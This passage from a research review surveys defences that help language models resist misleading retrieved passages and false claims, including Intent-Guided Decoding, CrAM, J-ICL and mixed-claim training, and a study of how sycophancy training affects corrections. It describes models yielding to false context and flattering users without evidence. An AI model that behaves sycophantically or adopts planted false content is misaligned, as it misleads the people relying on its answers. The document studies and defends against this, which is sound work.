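λ is positive when it favours the context and negative when it favours memory. Its sign depends on which run is more confident and on what the user wants. The initial trust in the context is 0.9 if the user has asked for the document's answer and 0.3 if the user wants the truth. The size of λ grows with the disagreement between the runs and shrinks if the favoured side looks unreliable, for example because the closed-book drafts differ.

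Suppose the ordinary run gives the false answer a probability of 0.60 and the true one 0.30. The context run gives them 0.90 and 0.05, and the memory run gives them 0.05 and 0.90. Suppose also that the user wants the truth, that the context and memory runs are equally confident, and that the maximum size of λ is 1. Then λ is 2 × 0.3 − 1 = −0.4. The false answer's probability is multiplied by 18^−0.4, or about 0.31, and the true answer's by 18^0.4, or about 3.2. The true answer goes from half as likely as the false one to about five times as likely.

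#### Results with true and false passages

Jin and colleagues tested five models on three question sets with accurate passages and three with misleading ones. They warned the models that the context might be misleading and told them to put the factually correct answer first. Despite these instructions, a misleading passage reduced Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on CounterFact, a set of simple facts, from 92.8% closed-book to 36.0%. Intent-Guided Decoding raised it to 89.4%.

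The table gives the average percentage of correct answers over each group of three question sets. The closed-book column covers the questions with misleading passages.

| Model | Accurate passages, ordinary | Accurate passages, adjusted | Misleading passages, ordinary | Misleading passages, adjusted | Closed-book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84.7 | 82.3 | 17.3 | 65.7 | 70.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.2 | 81.4 | 30.0 | 73.9 | 81.8 |
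| Llama-3-8B | 83.7 | 79.7 | 35.6 | 58.8 | 66.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 71.9 | 69.1 | 13.4 | 42.6 | 60.3 |
| Phi-4 | 81.3 | 77.3 | 32.5 | 56.9 | 61.1 |

The method lost 2 to 5 points with accurate passages and gained 23 to 48 with misleading ones. If a real system had the same gains and losses, the method would give a net gain once the share of misleading passages passed a threshold between 5% and 15%, depending on the model. That is far below the 54% needed for the five-step prompt of Chen and colleagues.

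The adjustment kept about nine-tenths of the benefit of retrieved passages on SQuAD, a set of questions about specific Wikipedia paragraphs. Qwen2.5-14B scored 31.2% closed-book, 94.2% with ordinary retrieval and 87.8% with the adjustment.

A simpler rule, which chooses between the model's closed-book and context-based answers by comparing its confidence in each, did much worse on this measure. It resisted false passages largely by ignoring passages in general. With Qwen2.5-14B, it scored 70.1% on misleading passages, close to Intent-Guided Decoding's 73.9%, but only 59.9% on accurate ones.

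Removing the token-level step lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on misleading passages by about 21 points. Using one closed-book prompt instead of three lowered it by 19 points but raised accuracy on accurate passages by 4, so a less stable estimate of the model's knowledge made the system more cautious about overriding the context. GPT-5 picked supporting extracts more accurately than simple word matching did, but the final answers became slightly worse.

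When users asked for the document's answer, the adjustment had the opposite effect. On questions where the passage contained a substituted name, it raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 63.0% to 81.0% for Qwen2.5-14B. The same method can therefore serve both someone checking what a contract says and someone checking a fact, provided the system has correct information about which answer the user wants, as it always did in these tests.

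The method's main limitation is that it can only recover facts the model has already learned. The tests also used short answers, and scoring on the misleading sets counted the older, unaltered fact as correct. A passage that correctly updates a fact the model has learned with high confidence would look much like the false passages in these sets, so a system set to favour the model's memory might ignore it.

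### Reducing attention to doubtful documents

Intent-Guided Decoding weighs the context against the model's memory but does not account for who wrote the documents. *CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of information, when available, in the form of a credibility score for each document. It reduces the influence of low-scoring documents inside the model.

When a model processes a token, each attention head divides its attention among the earlier tokens, with weights that add up to 1. CrAM multiplies the weight on every token in a document by that document's normalised score,

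(score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

and then rescales the weights to add up to 1 again. Tokens outside the documents, such as the question, keep a multiplier of 1.

Changing every head can damage the model, so Deng and colleagues look for the heads that spread false claims. They give the model several good documents and one false one, hide the false one from a single head, and measure how far the probability of the wrong answer falls. They rank the heads by the average drop over 100 questions, then use another 100 questions to decide how many heads to change.

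They tested the method with four Wikipedia passages and one false news-style article written by GPT-3.5. Some tests used perfect scores, with 10 for every Wikipedia passage and 1 for every false article, and in others GPT-3.5 assigned the scores. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on TriviaQA.

| Documents and method | Qwen1.5-7B | Llama2-13B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
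| Four accurate passages only | 55.3 | 62.5 | 64.3 |
| False article added, no remedy | 25.0 | 28.0 | 36.8 |
| Perfect scores stated in the prompt | 27.4 | 23.1 | 53.5 |
| CrAM, perfect scores | 52.9 | 59.9 | 64.4 |
| CrAM, GPT-3.5's scores | 52.1 | 56.2 | 62.2 |
| Low-scoring documents removed, GPT-3.5's scores | 49.5 | 54.4 | 57.7 |

Stating the scores in the prompt substantially helped only Llama3-8B, whereas changing the attention weights helped all three models.

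The large gains with perfect scores overstate the benefit of attention weighting, because a system that knew exactly which document was false could delete it and get the results in the first row. With GPT-3.5's scores, CrAM beat deletion by 1.8 to 4.5 points on this question set, which is a better estimate of what attention weighting adds.

The normalisation also causes problems. The lowest-scoring document always gets a multiplier of 0, even if the scores are 8 and 9 out of 10, so the selected heads may ignore a good document because another scored slightly higher. If every document is false, one of them still gets full weight. CrAM therefore works only if the scores rank the documents correctly and at least one document is trustworthy. Deng and colleagues did not report how many true corrections CrAM blocked, but a correct document with a wrongly low score would have little chance of correcting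 the model.

### Training on rules that do and don't apply

Further training can change a model's judgement without adding computation each time it answers, but it is hard to choose examples that don't just teach it to accept or reject everything. Li, Liu and colleagues built FakeContext-Bench to measure how often models adopt false rules taught by example. They propose Jurisdiction In-Context Learning (J-ICL), which pairs examples whose rule applies to the question with examples whose rule does not.

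A letter-counting task shows how they construct the data.

1. They start with worked examples that follow the ordinary rule. The letter "a" appears three times in "banana", so the answer is 3. A statement in the prompt says that the rule applies to the final question.
2. They alter the answers in the examples consistently, for instance by adding one, so that "banana" now gives 4.
3. They change the statement to indicate that the altered rule doesn't govern the final question. It might be a private alternative, an update that nobody has installed, or someone's personal theory.
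4. They keep the final question and its correct answer the same in both versions.

The model therefore has to follow the examples in one version and ignore them in the other. For lists and sequences, the researchers reverse or rotate the answers instead of adding to them. They also create several altered versions of the same task, with different false rules, wordings or arrangements of the examples. The full dataset has 16,875 groups from 102 kinds of task, with 33,419 altered versions.

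The training loss for one prompt is the usual one for a language model, applied only to the final answer:

ℓ = − Σ log p(answer token | prompt, earlier answer tokens)

The loss is small when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. The total combines three averages,

L = (1 − a − b) · L(ordinary) + a · L(applies / doesn't apply) + b · L(two that don't apply)

where a and b change during training. The first term covers ordinary examples, the second covers matched pairs with one applicable and one inapplicable rule, and the third covers pairs of altered versions. The model never sees a label saying that a rule applies. It has to work this out from the wording.

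The next table shows the change from each base model, in percentage points. ICLEval tests learning from valid examples, and "real answers" is the share of all FakeContext-Bench responses that gave the true answer. The Reality Rate leaves out responses that matched neither the true answer nor the false rule's answer.

| Model | ICLEval | Real answers | Reality Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +5.93 | +2.29 | −0.23 |
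| Qwen3-8B | +6.37 | +5.80 | +6.44 |
| Qwen3-14B | +6.13 | +12.97 | +12.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.94 | +15.74 | +22.83 |
| Average | +5.84 | +9.20 | +10.45 |

Every model got better at learning from valid examples, so J-ICL did not work by teaching models to ignore their prompts. Resistance to false rules improved much less evenly. The smallest model gave more real answers but also more false-rule answers, and the best model, Llama, still gave more false-rule answers than real ones.

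Without the inapplicable examples, Qwen3-8B's Reality Rate was 17.25%, below both the base model's 27.51% and the full method's 33.95%. Pairing mattered less for this measure. Drawing the same examples independently still gave a rate of 32.66%, although the ICLEval score fell by 4 points.

Li, Liu and colleagues also checked whether the models had only memorised phrases. When they reworded the statements about where a rule applied, Qwen3-8B kept an average gain of 5.12 points, but only 3.21 points when the new wording had little in common with the original. In another test, they labelled a rule "private" or "official" but said in both cases that it applied to the question. The trained model gave the same answer under both labels 96.77% of the time, so it hadn't just learned to reject anything marked private.

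All of these tests used worked examples of a rule. A false encyclopedia article contains no hint that it is someone's personal theory, so success on these tests is weak evidence that J-ICL would help with retrieved documents.

### Training on claims from users and documents

Li, Chu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to give the correct answer regardless of any claims about it in the prompt. They used the same two question sets as in their survey of 27 models. Each question could appear in 13 versions: with no claim, with a right or wrong claim from either a user or a document, or with claims from both in every combination and order. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models only on questions without claims.

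Their measures correspond to the two flip rates defined earlier, since the harmful flip rate is 100% minus their rate of keeping correct answers. All figures are percentages.

| Model and training | Harmful flips | Beneficial flips | Accuracy, true claims | Accuracy, false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 75 | 86 | 93.6 | 16.1 |
| Llama, no claims | 62 | 79 | 90.4 | 27.3 |
| Llama, mixed claims | 41 | 65 | 85.8 | 44.3 |
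| Qwen, original | 82 | 92 | 96.7 | 10.7 |
| Qwen, no claims | 69 | 88 | 96.7 | 21.4 |
| Qwen, mixed claims | 33 | 65 | 89.6 | 51.7 |

Mixed training cut harmful flips by 34 points in Llama and 49 in Qwen, but it also cut beneficial flips by 21 and 27 points. After this training, the models reject about a third of the true claims that could correct them. Mixed training gives higher accuracy than training on questions alone only if more than about a fifth of claims are false.

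This loss may be a sensible response to the training data. If the versions were equally common, a claim from a single source was wrong half the time, and a model that learned this should rely less on such claims. It would then rely too little on a company's checked documents. A developer could probably keep more corrections by matching the share of false claims in training to the share expected in use.

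Some of the improvement also came from the models getting better at answering the questions. Training without any claims raised closed-book accuracy by 10 points in both models and reduced harmful flips by 13. Neither kind of training taught the models to handle realistic passages, because the claims were short template sentences.

### How reducing sycophancy can block corrections

A developer may train a model against sycophancy without meaning to change how it uses documents. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* tests how suppressing sycophancy affects a model's response to true corrections. It defines *unsupported yielding* as changing a correct first answer to a wrong one after a user objects without giving new information, and *rational updating* as changing a wrong first answer to the correct one after reading supporting evidence. Before any intervention, the four models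 in the study yielded in 17% to 74% of cases and updated in 54% to 64%, averaged over four question sets.

The researchers compared three methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to favour the better of two responses. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on only the better response. Activation steering adds a vector to the model's internal activations while it answers, without changing its weights. They used each method to try to reduce yielding, increase updating, or do both.

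After DPO, Llama-3.1-8B's results vary widely between question sets. The figures are changes in percentage points, and the evidence came as a neutral reference note.

| Question set | Aim: less yielding, yielding | Aim: less yielding, updating | Joint aim, yielding | Joint aim, updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA (people and works) | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
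| EX-FEVER (fact checks) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA (mathematics) | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

On the fact checks, training against yielding removed far more corrections than capitulations, while on PopQA both behaviours improved. Across all four models, DPO reduced yielding in 12 of 16 combinations of model and question set, but updating got worse in 9 of those 12. Joint training did better, though it still improved one behaviour while worsening another in 7 of 16 combinations. Supervised fine-tuning had similar results. Updating got worse in 9 of the 13 combinations where yielding fell, and joint training improved one behaviour while worsening another in 6 of 16.

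These counts often overstate the trade-off because they include any decline, however small. For Llama-3.1 on TruthfulQA, a test set of only 120 questions, the researchers recorded a trade-off because updating fell by 3.0 points when the evidence came from the user, even though it hardly changed with a neutral note. The losses on the fact checks and the mathematics questions are too large to dismiss.

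Before DPO, Qwen3-8B yielded the least of the models, at 17.1%. Training it with DPO not to yield made it yield more often on all four question sets. Standard anti-sycophancy training can therefore increase sycophancy in a model that has little to begin with.

Yielding and updating seem to share parts of the model, as the weight-pruning experiment of Shapira and colleagues also suggested. Between 38% and 90% of the 50 neurons most closely linked to yielding were also among the 50 most closely linked to updating. When the researchers steered along only the part of each behaviour's direction that did not overlap with the other's, the number of settings that improved updating without increasing yielding rose only from 5 to 10 out of 36.

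This study used only correct evidence, so it doesn't show whether the trained models would have resisted a false document. Its results are still a reason why developers who reduce a model's sycophancy toward users should also retest how the model treats accurate documents.

### Access, cost and transfer

The remedies suit different kinds of system. The table shows what each one needs and whether researchers have tested it beyond the material used to develop it.

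| Remedy | What it needs | Added work per answer | Evidence of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues' signals | Access to the model's internals, some training | About 6% slower | Biomedical and financial questions |
| Intent-Guided Decoding | Token probabilities, the user's intent | Five runs of the model | Five models and six question sets, short answers only |
| CrAM | Attention weights, a score for each document | Scoring each document | Up to three false articles, but heads chosen on the same question sets |
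| J-ICL | Weights, matched training examples | None | Reworded rules, no retrieved passages |
| Mixed claims | Weights, questions with true and false claims | None | General ability kept, no new kinds of claim |

Once finished, training adds the least computation per query, but it fixes a level of trust that may suit one collection of documents and not another. The decoding and attention methods are easier to adjust, though they need more computation for each query. For example, a company could use Intent-Guided Decoding with high initial trust in its own handbook and lower initial trust in the open web, without retraining the model.

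The evidence for all five is weakest on transfer. None of these studies trained or tuned a remedy on one kind of context, such as short claims, and then measured both flip rates on another, such as long web pages. They also didn't test recent facts that had replaced an answer the model gave with high confidence. A remedy that protects confident answers is most likely to block a correction in those cases.
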